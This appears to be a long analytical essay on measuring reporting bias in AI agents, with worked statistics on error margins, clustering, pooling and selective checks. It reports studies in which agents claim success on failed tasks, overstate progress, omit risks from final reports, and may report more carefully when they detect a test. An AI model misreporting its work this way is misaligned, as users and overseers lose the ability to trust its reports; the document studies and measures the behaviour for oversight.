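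Less serious errors are common in the same collection. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, sampled one report per session and checked 435 of them by hand against the preceding work. Of these, 162 (37.2%) contained at least one claim that contradicted the record or went beyond what it established.

They also analysed 339 claims that agents had withdrawn or corrected after a user challenged them, and found that 69.3% overstated the success of the task. Dealing with such cases took an average of 4.3 more user messages and 12.7 minutes of recorded agent time. The effect of false claims that nobody challenged is unknown.

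### Why the rates differ so much

The published rates range from 0.1% to over 80%, mostly because the researchers counted different things:

| Study | Runs or reports included | What counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smyth and colleagues | Incomplete file reviews | False claim or silence | 80.4% |
| Smyth and colleagues | All file reviews | False claim or silence | 54.6% |
| Smyth and colleagues | All file reviews | False claim only | 35.9% |
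| Yang and colleagues | Reports from SWE-chat | Any false or unsupported claim | 37.2% |
| Zhang | SWE-chat sessions | Severe overselling | 1.8% |
| Zhang | Transluce sessions | Severe overselling | 0.1% |

Including the complete reviews reduces the OverclaimBench figure from 80.4% to 54.6%, and leaving out silence reduces it to 35.9%. The last figure is close to the 37.2% for ordinary reports only by coincidence, because OverclaimBench checks one kind of claim in demanding tasks, while Yang and colleagues checked every kind of claim in whatever tasks developers set.

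The gap between 37.2% and 1.8% is more informative, since both figures come from SWE-chat. The severity threshold probably explains most of it. The difference in units can't explain it, because a session may contain several reports, so it is more likely than a single report to include a false one. For a developer deciding whether to believe a particular "done", 37.2% is the better starting point, since even a minor false claim can cause rework. The 1.8% is a better guide to how often a report is seriously misleading.

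Even with the same judge and threshold, the rate was 1.8% in one setting and 0.1% in the other. The two groups of sessions differ in their users, tasks and models, so it isn't clear which of these caused the difference.

Some studies find false reports only where a user complained. Tang and colleagues (2026) used developers' objections to identify failures in 20,574 coding sessions. Inaccurate self-reporting made up 22.58% of those failures, not of all sessions, and the figure leaves out every false report that a developer believed.

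Using an automatic judge can also change the measured rate of unsupported claims. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich used a language model to decide whether the log supported claims that simple rules couldn't match to it. They then checked 99 of its verdicts by hand. The model had accepted 66 of the claims, but the human reviewer found support for only 29 of those. The resulting estimate was that 35.3% of all claims were unsupported, but because of these errors they concluded only that the true share was probably higher.

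### What final reports leave out

An accurate report can still leave out most of the work. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich compared the final message with the full log of actions in 5,115 of the 5,851 SWE-chat sessions they studied. On average, the message referred to 9.4% of the actions. A typical session had 59 actions and a final message with four claims, so much of the omission is ordinary summarising. The comparison is also somewhat unfair to the agents, because the collection contains about seven agent responses per session, and earlier ones may have covered some of the work that the last one omitted.

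Omissions from the final message were only a weak sign that the developer would later change or remove the agent's code. In sessions where this happened, final messages left out only 1.6 percentage points more of the agent's actions than in other sessions. Reports were less reliable about the order of events when an agent had departed from its plan. The further the work moved from the plan, the more the report tended to resemble the plan instead of the work.

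Most users need to know about failed checks and remaining risks, but not about every action. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What Coding Agents Leave Unsaid*, measured how much of this information reaches the reader. They wrote 4,799 questions about the state of the work in 37 coding tasks and had a language model answer them from different sources. It scored 52.0% when it read only the user's instructions and the agent's reports, and 92.7% when it read the full record. For 30 tasks in which the agent's fix passed hidden tests, the scores at the end were 57.1% and 91.9%, so the gap remained even when the agent succeeded.

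In one of these tasks, an agent working on the web framework Django discovered that its change could cause a server error on some sites if a user changed their password and then visited from another device. The agent's reports did not convey this condition, so someone relying on the reports would have had no reason to test for it.

The reports often mentioned the relevant topic but gave too little detail to answer the question. Just mentioning a missing fact did not improve the scores. Rewriting the reports at the same length, with access to the full record, raised scores by about eight points.

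Asking the agents directly worked much better. They scored 93.6% on Xu and colleagues' questions. However, the researchers had written those questions from the full record, so they already knew what to ask about. A user can ask standard questions, such as which checks failed and what the agent did not test, but may never think to ask about a second device.

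## Estimating a model's bias from its track record

Error rates vary so much between models, tasks and ways of asking that published figures are a poor guide to a particular agent. Checking a few dozen of that agent's own runs is more informative. A track record pairs a model's past reports with the true progress in the same runs, and its average error is an estimate of the model's reporting bias. Working out how far off this estimate could be is harder than computing it, because forty checked runs often contain much less information than forty independent ones would.

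### What each record must hold

Each record covers one report and should contain the report, the true progress at that moment, the stage of the run, the type of task, the model version and the harness, including the agent's instructions and tools. The calculations below also need a task identifier, the date and the reason somebody checked the run. A run that ended without a report should also get a record, with the report marked as missing.

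Wiedmann, Girrbach and colleagues (2026) found in *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* that a model's name alone is not enough to estimate its bias. They gave agents four scientific tasks, such as estimating the redshift of galaxies from images, and varied the model, the time limit, the information in the prompt and other settings. In some settings the agent also had to predict its own score. These predictions were too high on average, and the smallest of three Qwen models was more overconfident than the two larger ones. Giving the agent a full recipe for the task sharply reduced the average error and its spread. A tool that scored the agent's current answer also reduced the error sharply, but telling the agent to verify its answer did not. A bias measured without such a tool therefore no longer applies after someone adds one.

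Stage matters because the bias can change during a run, as it did for the household agents. Some of those runs were too short to have early, middle and late stages, so Yang and colleagues had to average each stage over a somewhat different set of runs. Comparing stages within the same runs is a better way to tell whether the bias grows during a run.

### The estimate and its margin of error

Suppose a team has checked 40 final reports from one model in one harness. The mean report is 85% and the mean true progress is 70%, so the estimated bias is +15 points. The individual errors have a standard deviation of 20 points. Another 40 runs would have given a somewhat different average, and the standard error measures how much such averages typically vary:

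standard error = 20 / √40 = 3.2 points

A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors to each side of the estimate, which here gives about +9 to +21 points. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) describes this method for benchmark scores, and it works the same way for errors in reports. The team can be fairly confident that the model overstates its progress, but can't tell whether it does so by 10 points or 20.

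The team should compute the 20 points from the error in each run, not from the two averages separately. Suppose the reports have a standard deviation of 15 points and the true values have one of 25, with a correlation of 0.6. Treating the reports and true values as unrelated would inflate the standard error to 4.6 points, because it ignores the agent's tendency to report more progress when it has done more. Miller recommends pairing results in the same way when comparing two models on the same questions.

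This interval relies on averages following a bell curve, which is safe for large samples. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, argue that the interval is usually far too narrow with fewer than a few hundred data points. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, simulated many alternatives for samples of 15 to 100. For scores with a fixed range, Arawjo recommends a *t* interval computed on the log-odds scale, which cannot extend beyond the possible values. To use it here, the team first rescales the errors from a range of −100 to +100 to a range of 0 to 1. The resulting interval is again about +9 to +21, so the choice of method makes little difference in this example.

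It matters more for yes-or-no outcomes. If 20 checks find no false claims, the usual formula gives a margin of error of zero. The Wilson interval, which Arawjo recommends for such data, runs from 0% to 16%. For samples below 100, Arawjo also strongly advises against bootstrap intervals, which come from resampling the observed runs many times. These intervals were too narrow in nearly every simulation. Arawjo's software, evalstats, gives no statistics for fewer than 15 cases.

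An average error can describe few of the runs even when the interval around it is correct. In the file reviews described earlier, Smyth and colleagues found that agents that had read less than a tenth of the files claimed a complete review about as often as agents that had read nearly all of them. The claim was wrong by more than 90 percentage points for the first group and almost right for the second. Plotting each error against true progress takes little time and would reveal this pattern.

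### Several runs of the same task

Now suppose the 40 runs are five attempts at each of eight tasks. If the model badly overstates its progress on one attempt, it will probably do so on other attempts at the same task, so the later attempts add less information. The intraclass correlation, ρ, is the share of the error variance that comes from differences between tasks. If ρ is 0, another attempt at the same task is as informative as an attempt at a new task, and if ρ is 1, it adds no information.

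The design effect, which comes from Leslie Kish's work on survey sampling, is the factor by which clustering increases the variance of the average. With *m* runs per task and ρ = 0.5:

design effect = 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ = 1 + 4 × 0.5 = 3

The standard error grows by a factor of √3, from 3.2 to 5.5 points, and the interval widens to about +4 to +26. The 40 runs give about as much information as 13 runs of different tasks would. This interval is still a little too narrow, because the team has only eight tasks from which to estimate how much tasks differ. Replacing 1.96 with the *t* value for eight groups, 2.36, gives +2 to +28.

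Clustering has large effects in real evaluations. Miller found that on a reading test with several questions per passage, the correct standard error was three times the naive one. *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026) compared tests of 100 maths problems from 100 templates with tests of ten problems from each of ten templates. The standard deviation of the score was 2.7 points with 100 templates and 9.2 with ten. With ten templates, 95% confidence intervals that ignored the templates contained the true score only 51% of the time.

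Standard corrections don't fully solve this when there are few groups. Resampling whole templates raised the coverage in Qiu's test to 85%. The same method reached 53% for coding tasks from two software repositories and 0% for tasks from one, since a single repository contains no information about how repositories differ. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values in language models, cites a rule of thumb from econometrics that such corrections need about 50 groups.

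Qiu had more success with a correlation estimated from other data. Widening the intervals by the resulting design effect brought coverage to between 93% and 98% on the tests with few templates or repositories. A team with eight tasks should therefore take ρ from a larger earlier record if it has one. That record should cover the same model and kind of task, because ρ varied considerably between systems on the same benchmark.

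A correlation of 0.5 is plausible for repeated attempts at a task. Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025), in *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, ran agents up to 64 times on each question and found correlations from 0.30 to 0.77. Those figures are for whether the agent succeeded, and errors in its reports may cluster more or less than that. Reports from the same run can cluster even more strongly, as they did in the telecom tasks, so they need the same treatment, with the run as the group.

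Splitting the variance shows whether to add runs or tasks. In the example, the errors have a variance of 20² = 400, of which 200 comes from differences between tasks and 200 from differences between runs of the same task:

variance of the average = 200/8 + 200/40 = 30, and √30 = 5.5

Running the same eight tasks ten times as often would reduce the standard error only to 5.0 points, whereas spreading the original 40 runs over 40 tasks would reduce it to 3.2. Mustahsan and colleagues reach the same conclusion for measuring accuracy.

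Repeated runs are still useful. The team needs them to estimate ρ and to compare two set-ups on fixed tasks. Such comparisons took about five runs per set-up in Wiedmann and colleagues' experiments, where 42% of set-ups finished the task in some runs but not in others. Repeats also help if the agent will only ever do these eight tasks, for instance as nightly jobs. Differences between the tasks then add no sampling error, and the standard error is √(200/40) = 2.2 points.

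### How many runs to check

The same quantities give the number of runs needed for a chosen margin of error:

runs = (1.96 × standard deviation / margin)² × design effect

With a standard deviation of 20 points and ρ = 0.5, the numbers are:

| Margin of error | One run per task | Five runs per task |
|---|---|---|
| ±10 points | 16 runs | 50 runs of 10 tasks |
| ±5 points | 62 runs | 185 runs of 37 tasks |
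| ±3 points | 171 runs | 515 runs of 103 tasks |

Running each task five times instead of once requires about three times as many runs in total but fewer tasks, which may save effort if writing a check for a new task takes more work than running the agent again. Yes-or-no claims need larger samples than percentages do. Estimating a false-claim rate of about 24% to within 5 points takes 281 independent checks.

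A team that only wants to know whether there is any bias can use Miller's formula for detecting a difference. It needs about 126 runs of different tasks for an 80% chance of detecting a bias of 5 points, but only 32 for a bias of 10 points. The team can estimate the standard deviation and ρ from runs it has already checked. In Qiu's coding test, the results of three earlier systems predicted the effect of using fewer repositories to within 1% in the median case, though individual predictions were off by up to 13%. *evalci* (2026), a free Python library, calculates clustered errors and sample sizes from a table of individual results.

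### Borrowing information from other models

When a team has only a few runs of one model, it can use results from other models it has tested to make its estimate of that model's bias more stable. This method is called partial pooling. *The Bayesian Way* (2025), an overview of Bayesian statistics, describes it as a balance between information from the individual unit and information shared across the group.

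Suppose the other models' biases average +10 points, with a standard deviation of 5 points between models. The new model's own estimate is +15 with a standard error of 5.5. The weight on its own estimate is the variance between models divided by that variance plus the squared standard error:

weight = 25 / (25 + 30) = 0.45

pooled estimate = 0.45 × 15 + 0.55 × 10 = about +12

The interval, which was +4 to +26, narrows to about +5 to +20. If the 40 runs had come from 40 tasks, the model's own estimate would have been more precise, with a weight of 0.71, and the pooled estimate would have been about +14.

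The 5 points must be the spread of the true biases, which is smaller than the spread of the measured ones because measurement adds noise. If the measured biases have a standard deviation of 7.4 points and each has a standard error of 5.5, the true spread is √(7.4² − 5.5²), or about 5. For yes-or-no claims, *Statistical Uncertainty Quantification for Aggregate Performance Metrics in Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2025) describes a version that works with counts and reduces the noise from tasks with few questions.

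Pooling helps most when the models are similar and each has few checked runs. It can also hide the bias of a model that is unlike the others, as Claude Opus 5 was when it underrated its finished programs. If the new model in the example had a measured bias of −12, pooling would move the estimate to zero, and a model that understates its progress would appear unbiased.

The team can guard against this by also reporting the unpooled estimate and checking how unusual it is. A new model's measured bias should typically differ from the group average by about √(25 + 30) = 7.4 points. A value of −12 is 22 points away, about three times that, so the team should leave the model out of the pool and check more of its runs. The problem is smaller when models differ widely. With a spread of 20 points between models, the weight on the model's own estimate rises to 0.93, and pooling changes little.

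### Two rates for false claims of completion

For yes-or-no reports, a team can measure the share of the agent's completion claims that are false, or the share of its failures that it reports as successes. Both rates have the same numerator, the number of false claims, but they can differ greatly because their denominators differ.

Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, classified the final messages in 9,876 customer-service runs by eight models. Of these runs, 1,730 failed, and in 616 of the failures the agent claimed success. The last column of the table assumes that agents claimed success in every successful run:

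| Type of service | Success rate | Failures reported as successes | Success claims that were false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 78% | 45% | 11% |
| Retail | 78% | 47% | 12% |
| Telecom | 89% | 3% | 0.4% |
| All | 82% | 36% | 7% |

The figures are approximate. Advani sorted the messages by word patterns, which matched a human reader's judgement in 91.5% of a sample of 200. This method left another 361 failures unclassified because their messages were ambiguous. If all of those were also false claims of success, 11% of success claims would be false instead of 7%.

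Someone who has just read "done" needs to know what share of such claims are false, which depends heavily on how often the agent succeeds. If these agents had succeeded in only 40% of their runs and still reported 36% of their failures as successes, 35% of their success claims would have been false. In the file reviews by Smyth and colleagues, where most runs were incomplete, the share of failures reported as successes and the share of success claims that were false are both 53%, assuming that agents claimed a complete review whenever they had opened every file.

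The share of failures that a model reports as successes is better for comparing how models report when they fail, because it is less affected by how often they succeed. In Advani's data it ranged from 13% for GPT-5.2 to 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking. However, only failed runs count towards it, so estimating it takes more runs than it may seem. In *CodeActionBench*, Lyu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 5 control a simulated robot in two harnesses, with 75 attempts in each. It claimed success in 34.2% of its failed attempts in one harness and 26.8% in the other. Those rates come from 38 and 41 failures, so the 7-point difference has a margin of error of about 20 points and may be due to chance.

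### When the checked runs are not a random sample

Teams tend to check the runs that look suspicious. That is a sensible way to find false claims, but a poor way to estimate how common they are. Suppose an automatic monitor flags 100 of 1,000 completion claims. The team checks all 100 and a random 45 of the other 900:

| | Claims | Checked | False | Claims each check represents | Estimated false claims |
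|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 100 | 100 | 60 | 1 | 60 |
| Not flagged | 900 | 45 | 9 | 20 | 180 |
| Total | 1,000 | 145 | 69 | | 240 |

The raw rate is 69 of 145, or 48%, while the weighted rate is 240 of 1,000, or 24%. The weighted rate uses inverse-probability weighting, in which the weight of each check is one divided by the chance that the team would select that claim. The method also works for errors in percentages. More checks of the same kind would not fix the raw rate. *Designing Service Systems from Textual Evidence* (2026) proves that a simple average of selectively checked outcomes can stay wrong however many checks there are.

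The distortion can be even larger than in this example. Advani used a simple text classifier to flag the most suspicious 10% of runs. Half of the flagged runs contained false claims, compared with about 7% of all runs in which the agent claimed success or succeeded. A track record built only from flagged runs would have overstated the rate of false claims about sevenfold.

In the invented example, three quarters of the estimated false claims are ones the monitor did not flag, and their estimated number is based on nine cases. The 95% interval for the overall rate runs from about 16% to 36%. All of this uncertainty comes from the unflagged claims, so further checks should go there. *Who Is the Regression About?* (2026), which deals with categories assigned by language models, also recommends sampling both flagged and unflagged cases. In its example, 13% of postings belong to a category and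 the model misses 55% of those. A random sample of 250 postings would contain only about 18 missed ones, and the precision of the corrected estimate depends on them.

Weighting becomes unstable when some claims have a very small chance of selection. If the team had checked only 5 of the 900 unflagged claims, each would have represented 180, and one false claim would have added 18 percentage points to the overall rate. *Don't Match the Noise* (2026) notes this problem and adds that the weights are unknown when people check whatever is convenient. For instance, if a team checked some runs because a customer complained, and it doesn't know how likely a complaint was, it can't weight those runs. It should leave them out of the estimate and draw a separate random sample.

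Aiming checks at places where errors occurred in the past can also make estimates less reliable. *The Delegation Blind Spot* (2026) simulated a shift in errors that could not be seen in the available records. With about 100 checks, intervals from sampling aimed at past errors contained the true value 88.9% of the time, compared with 93.9% for uniform sampling. The simulation was deliberately severe, but a model update could plausibly cause a similar shift.

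If careful checks take too much work to do on every run, adding an automatic check of every run can make the estimate of bias more precise. Suppose a language model estimates true progress in 400 runs, and the agent's reports are 8 points above those estimates on average. Careful checks of a random 40 of the runs show that the model's estimates are themselves 7 points too high on average. The agent's estimated bias is then 8 + 7 = +15 points. This is the basic form of prediction-powered inference, which Arawjo adapted for small samples. If the squared correlation between the automatic and careful checks is 0.4, the combined estimate is about as precise as one from 62 careful checks alone. Below 0.2, Arawjo considers the automatic check too poor to use. The method requires choosing the runs for careful checks at random.

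### Keeping the record current

A new model version needs a new track record, because its bias may be very different, as it was among the GPT models in the telecom tasks. Other features of false reports also change. Advani trained a classifier on runs by 2024 models, and it had an AUROC of 0.73 on later models. When trained on the later models and tested on new tasks, the classifier had an AUROC of 0.83.

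The old record can still serve as a rough starting point. Suppose a new version replaces the model in the example, which had an estimated bias of +15 points with a standard error of 5.5. If earlier updates typically changed the bias by about 10 points, +15 can still serve as a prediction for the new version, but its standard error rises to √(5.5² + 10²) = 11.4 points. The team then checks ten runs of the new version, all on different tasks, and finds an average error of −2 with a standard error of 6.3. Weighting each figure by one over its squared standard error gives a combined estimate of +2, with an interval from about −9 to +13. A plain average of the ten new runs and the old forty would have given about +12, and the team would have kept assuming that the model overstates its progress.

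Checking a small random share of runs every week reveals such changes sooner than an occasional large audit. It also catches changes that nobody announced, such as an edited prompt or a different mix of tasks. A weekly average from a handful of runs will move by several points by chance alone, so the team should check whether a shift exceeds the margin of error before concluding that the model has changed.

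Changing the check can also shift the measured bias. If the team adds stricter tests, measured progress will fall and measured bias will rise, even if the agent works and reports as before. The team can rescore old runs with the new tests if it has saved their output.

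## Testing whether the bias is the same on other tasks

Suppose a team has built its track record from coding runs, and the same agent now starts writing research summaries. The measured bias of +15 points can help the team correct the agent's reports on the new work only if the bias is stable, meaning it stays about the same across task types, stages of a run and settings. Published results give little reason to assume this, but the team can test it on its own runs.

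### Splitting the error into parts

The error in one report is the sum of five terms:

error = overall average + model part + task part + combined part + noise

The model part is the difference between one model's average error and the average for all models. The task part is the corresponding difference for one type of task. The combined part is whatever remains of a particular model's bias on a particular type of task. Two invented models show why the split matters:

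| | Coding | Research | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | +20 | +20 | +20 |
| Model B | +5 | +35 | +20 |
| Average | +12.5 | +27.5 | +20 |

Both models overstate their progress by 20 points on average, so the model part is zero. Subtracting 20 from every report corrects A's reports, but it makes B's coding reports 15 points too low and leaves its research reports 15 points too high. Half of each error is the task part (−7.5 for coding and +7.5 for research), and the other half is B's combined part. A's combined part has the opposite signs, so it cancels the task part.

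A single correction per model therefore works only if the task part and the combined part are both small. If only the task part is large, the team can still estimate its model's bias on research by taking that model's bias on coding and adding the amount by which other models' bias rises between coding and research. This doesn't work if the combined part is also large. In the example, A's bias doesn't change between the two types of task and B's rises by 30 points, so using either model to predict the other would be off by 30 points.

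Noise alone can produce a nonzero combined part. If each of the four figures is based on 40 different tasks and the standard deviation is 20 points, the combined part has a standard error of 1.6 points, so a value of 7.5 points is very unlikely to be due to chance. With five tasks per figure, the standard error is 4.5 points, and the same result could be due to chance.

### Leaving out one type of task

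A more practical test is to predict the bias on a type of task that the estimate has not used. The team leaves out one type, averages each model's bias over the others, and compares that average with the model's actual bias on the type left out. It then repeats this for every type. Here are three invented models with three types of task:

| | Coding | Research | Customer service |
|---|---|---|---|
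| Model A | +20 | +24 | +16 |
| Model B | +5 | +35 | +20 |
| Model C | +2 | +10 | 0 |

For B on research, the prediction is the average of +5 and +20, or 12.5 points, which misses the true figure by 22.5. The team should compare this with two simpler methods. Making no correction misses by the full 35 points. A shared correction, which is the average of all three models on coding and customer service, is 10.5 points and misses by 24.5. The average misses over the three types are:

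| | No correction | Shared correction | Model's own correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 20.0 | 5.3 | 4.0 |
| Model B | 20.0 | 13.7 | 15.0 |
| Model C | 4.0 | 10.7 | 6.0 |
| All models | 14.7 | 9.9 | 8.3 |

The model's own correction does best overall, but it is clearly worth using only for A. For B it is slightly worse than the shared correction, and C's reports are more accurate with no correction. If each figure came from 40 runs, the correction would miss by about 3 points on average even if the bias were perfectly stable, so A's result is close to the best possible.

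The team has to hold out whole types of task. If it held out random runs instead, every type would appear on both sides of the comparison, and the test would show only that the bias is stable on familiar types of task. Python coding and Java coding probably shouldn't count as separate types, since a bias that is the same on both may still change on research tasks.

### Hard tasks, easy tasks and visible failures

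Much of the variation in bias between tasks probably comes from difficulty. In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) asked 11 models for their confidence on six sets of questions. The models were 88% confident on average and right 79% of the time. They were overconfident on hard logic puzzles, but all except the smallest were underconfident on science trivia and reading comprehension.

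These sets differ in subject as well as difficulty, so the researchers also designed a test that varies only the difficulty. The model guesses the age at which a person died, given the person's sex and a minimum age, and states the probability that its guess is within a certain number of years of the actual age. The true probability comes from official life tables. When the guess had to be within one year, the models' average confidence was 34.2% and the true probability was 9.6%, a bias of +24.6 points. When it had to be within 20 years, the figures were 80.5% and 92.0%, a bias of −11.5 points.

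This happens because an agent's confidence changes less with task difficulty than its success rate does. An agent that always forecasts an 80% chance of success has a bias of −10 points on tasks where it succeeds 90% of the time and +50 points on tasks where it succeeds 30% of the time. Similarly, an agent that always ends by claiming success has a bias equal to its failure rate.

A small experiment with browser agents shows the second case. One developer had two models, Mistral Small and gpt-oss-120b, attempt four tasks 20 times each, and a script checked the page afterwards. Neither model ever reported a failure. Both logged in correctly every time, so they made no false claims on that task. On two others, they made false claims in 90–100% of runs. On the fourth, which involved deleting items, Mistral Small made 12 false claims and gpt-oss-120b made 2. About 91% of the variation in these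 rates comes from the task, 2% from the model and 7% from the combination of the two, which includes some noise.

When the developer cleared the browser's cookies halfway through a login, Mistral Small reported the failure in 18 of 20 runs. The login page reappeared, which made this failure obvious, whereas the ordinary failures produced no error. The experiment covered only eight combinations of model and task, and nobody has repeated it independently. The rates can also change between sessions with nearly identical settings, as when a third model's rate of false claims about logging in ranged from 10% to 60%.

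Larger studies also found that the rate of false claims depends on the type of task. In the customer-service runs that Advani classified, agents reported nearly half of their failures as successes in airline and retail tasks, but only 3% in telecom, a figure based on just 15 false claims. The simulated telecom customer could check whether the repair had worked, which may have reduced false claims, but telecom tasks also differed from the rest in other ways.

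Advani also studied AppWorld, the benchmark of everyday app tasks, where agents record "success" or "fail" in a database. Among failed runs with a recorded status, agents claimed success in 94.5% of those involving Spotify and 65.2% of those involving Amazon. Advani suggests that failure is harder to hide when the task is to place an order or make a payment.

Agents made false claims in a smaller share of their failed runs on difficult tasks, at 70.1% on the hardest level and 88.2% on the easiest. This is consistent with the results on confidence, because agents usually fail more often on hard tasks. If they failed 20% of the easy tasks and 60% of the hard ones, false claims would make up about 18% of all easy runs and 42% of all hard ones. Recording the failure rate for each type of task along with the bias would help a team see whether a change in bias reflects different reporting or just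 more failures.

### Where models agree and where they differ

Some biases are similar across models, so it is reasonable to use the same correction for all of them. All eight of Yang and colleagues' household agents overstated their progress late in a run. Subtracting 16 points from each model's late reports would have left no model more than about 6 points off on average. A team with no track record for a new model could start from a figure like this if its tasks were similar.

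Models can also share a weakness in discrimination, which is how well their confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. *Do LLMs Know What They Know?* (2026) tested four small models on factual questions and found that all four discriminated worst on science and technology. This shared weakness doesn't show that the models had the same bias, because discrimination and bias are different properties.

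Other results show that much of the bias depends on the particular combination of model and task. Michael and colleagues measured how strongly each model's overconfidence rose with difficulty in the age-guessing test. When the best achievable success rate fell by 10 points, overconfidence rose by about 10 points for Claude Haiku 3 but by only 0.5 for DeepSeek-R1. Bias on easy questions would therefore be a fairly good guide to bias on hard ones for R1, but a poor one for Haiku. Overconfidence generally changed much less with difficulty in reasoning models than in the others.

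Which model reports its stage more accurately can depend on how far the run has progressed. In the telecom conversations that Wang and colleagues scored, gpt-5.5 named the right stage 76 percentage points more often at completion than mid-task, while gpt-6-astra did so 52 points less often, so a correction based only on the stage could not work for both models.

In the experiment by Kaddour and colleagues, the bias in success forecasts depended more on when the model was asked than on which model it was. The three models' biases differed by at most 21 points when they were asked after the work, but Claude Opus 4.5's bias changed by 47 points between the start and the three-quarter mark.

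An improvement on one kind of task may not carry over to another either. In experiments by Barkan and colleagues, newer Claude models improved on short Python problems, but the Sonnet models still grew more overconfident during long coding tasks. Every model they tested was overconfident in both experiments. That result is a better guide to whether to discount a coding agent's forecasts than to how much to discount them.

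In the file reviews studied by Smyth and colleagues, the rate of misleading reports varied widely between scenarios. Agents admitted gaps more often when reviewing mathematical proofs than in the other reviews, although the instruction to state the review's scope was the same.

### Corrections tried on new tasks

Zhang, Xiong and Wu (2026), in *Agentic Confidence Calibration*, ran a test close to leaving out one type of task. Their correction estimates an agent's chance of success from the probabilities that the model assigned to its own words throughout the run. They fitted it on one set of questions and applied it unchanged to others. The table compares its expected calibration error with that of a correction fitted on the new set itself:

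| Fitted on | Applied to | Error | Error if fitted on the new set |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA (factual questions) | HotpotQA (questions that combine several facts) | 0.113 | 0.116 |
| SimpleQA | GPQA (hard science questions) | 0.435 | 0.124 |
| MMLU-Pro (multiple-choice questions) | Humanity's Last Exam (very hard questions) | 0.457 | 0.072 |
| MMLU-Pro | StrategyQA (yes-or-no questions) | 0.056 | 0.079 |
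| Seven sets together | GAIA (assistant tasks that need tools) | 0.128 | 0.169 |

The correction carried over well to some tasks and was nearly useless on others. On GPQA, the agent's stated confidence had an error of 0.454 without correction, and the correction from SimpleQA hardly reduced it. A task's subject did not reliably predict whether the correction would work. Zhang and colleagues attribute the good result on StrategyQA to its short answers, which resemble those in MMLU-Pro.

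Corrections fitted on more varied data worked better. Those fitted within a single domain had errors of about 0.26 on GAIA, twice that of the correction fitted on all seven sets. A team that expects new kinds of work should therefore spread its checked runs over many types of task. However, these results are for probabilities inside the model, and results for the agent's written reports may differ.

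A few checked runs on the new type of task can show whether an old correction is likely to work. *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (2026), which corrects the confidence that models express in words, found that a correction fitted on one dataset worked almost as well on another with similar biases. When the biases differed more, fitting the correction on the new dataset tended to work better.

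A model can have a low average error over many tasks and still be biased on individual ones. *Zuse* (2026) describes a decision model for European languages whose pooled calibration error was low because overconfidence on some sources offset underconfidence on others. The gap between confidence and accuracy ranged from −7.1 to +9.1 points across sources. It depended more on the task than on the language, so a user who moves the model to a new task needs to remeasure its calibration, while a new language on a familiar task requires less checking.

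### From tests to ordinary use

The bias measured in tests may differ from the bias in ordinary use, partly because a model may detect that it is being tested and report more carefully. Smyth and colleagues tried to reduce this risk with neutral instructions, but none of the studies compared here measured how much detecting a test changes a model's reports.

Tests also tend to run in cleaner conditions than real work. *StressWeb* (2026) altered the web pages that agents had to use. The agents then succeeded much less often but still claimed success at a comparatively high rate. In the worst case, they claimed 5.3 times as many successes as they achieved. Even on unaltered pages, claims and results differed noticeably. A bias measured in clean conditions will therefore probably be too low for agents that work on unfamiliar or changing websites.

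A team can check whether its agent's bias is the same on ordinary work by drawing a random sample of ordinary jobs and verifying them afterwards. If it has 40 runs from tests and 40 from ordinary work, with the same standard deviation of 20 points, the difference between the two biases has a margin of error of about 9 points, so a smaller difference could be chance. To find out whether the biases differ because the agent recognises tests, the team could run copies of the ordinary jobs with obvious signs of a test added, such as a scoring sheet among the files, and compare the reports.

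### Changing the harness

The harness can determine whether an agent reports failure at all. In two of the four agent designs in Advani's AppWorld data, agents recorded "success" all 2,602 times they recorded a status, whether or not the task had succeeded. In the other two, they recorded "fail" in 454 of 2,468 cases, or 18%. All four designs ran on models from the same four families, so the difference probably comes from the designs. A bias measured in either of the first two designs would mostly reflect how often the agent failed, and would be a poor guide to how the same model reports in a harness that makes it easy to admit failure.

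Smaller changes to a task can also affect the bias. As described earlier, requiring subagents made incomplete file reviews more likely to be misleading, and withdrawing a tool while reassigning the next step made false completion claims far more common. Changes to the environment can matter too. In 34 of 89 runs of the browser experiment, the third model logged in, clicked the logout link and then claimed success. After the developer added three links above the logout link, it did this in none of 26 runs. But the agent was no better at recognising when it had finished, so another layout change could bring the bias back.

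The company that hosts a model might also affect the bias. Smyth and colleagues ran Qwen3.8-27B through two providers, with 50 runs on each. The model falsely claimed a complete review in 50% of runs on one and 34% on the other. This 16-point gap has a margin of error of about 19 points, so it may be due to chance, but it is large enough to justify recording the provider and checking some runs after switching providers.

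### The study that would settle it

No published study appears to have tested whether a model's reporting bias on one kind of agent work correlates with its bias on another. *Metacognition in LLMs* (2026), a survey of how models monitor their own knowledge, treats whether this ability is consistent across domains as an open question and cites early evidence that it is domain-specific.

The closest measurement is in *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition* (Moran and Whiting, 2026), which asked 20 models whether they could solve particular problems and compared how often each model said yes under five ways of asking. The typical correlation between two of these rates was about 0.5, so a model's rate under one way of asking accounts for about a quarter of the variation between models under another. Gemini models were consistently the most confident.

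This suggests that models have a general tendency towards confidence or caution, but it is weak evidence about reporting bias. The five sets of answers came from only two benchmarks, one of mathematics and one of general knowledge, so some of the correlations compare answers about the same benchmark. With 20 models, a single correlation of 0.5 has a 95% confidence interval from about 0.07 to 0.77. Most importantly, the rates don't account for how often the models were right, so a model that says yes more often may be better at the task.

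A direct study could give 20 models 40 tasks from each of eight types, for a total of 6,400 runs. Every model would use the same harness and answer the same questions about its progress, and the researchers would settle on the independent checks beforehand. They would then split the errors into the parts described above, leave out each task type in turn, and correlate the models' biases across task types.

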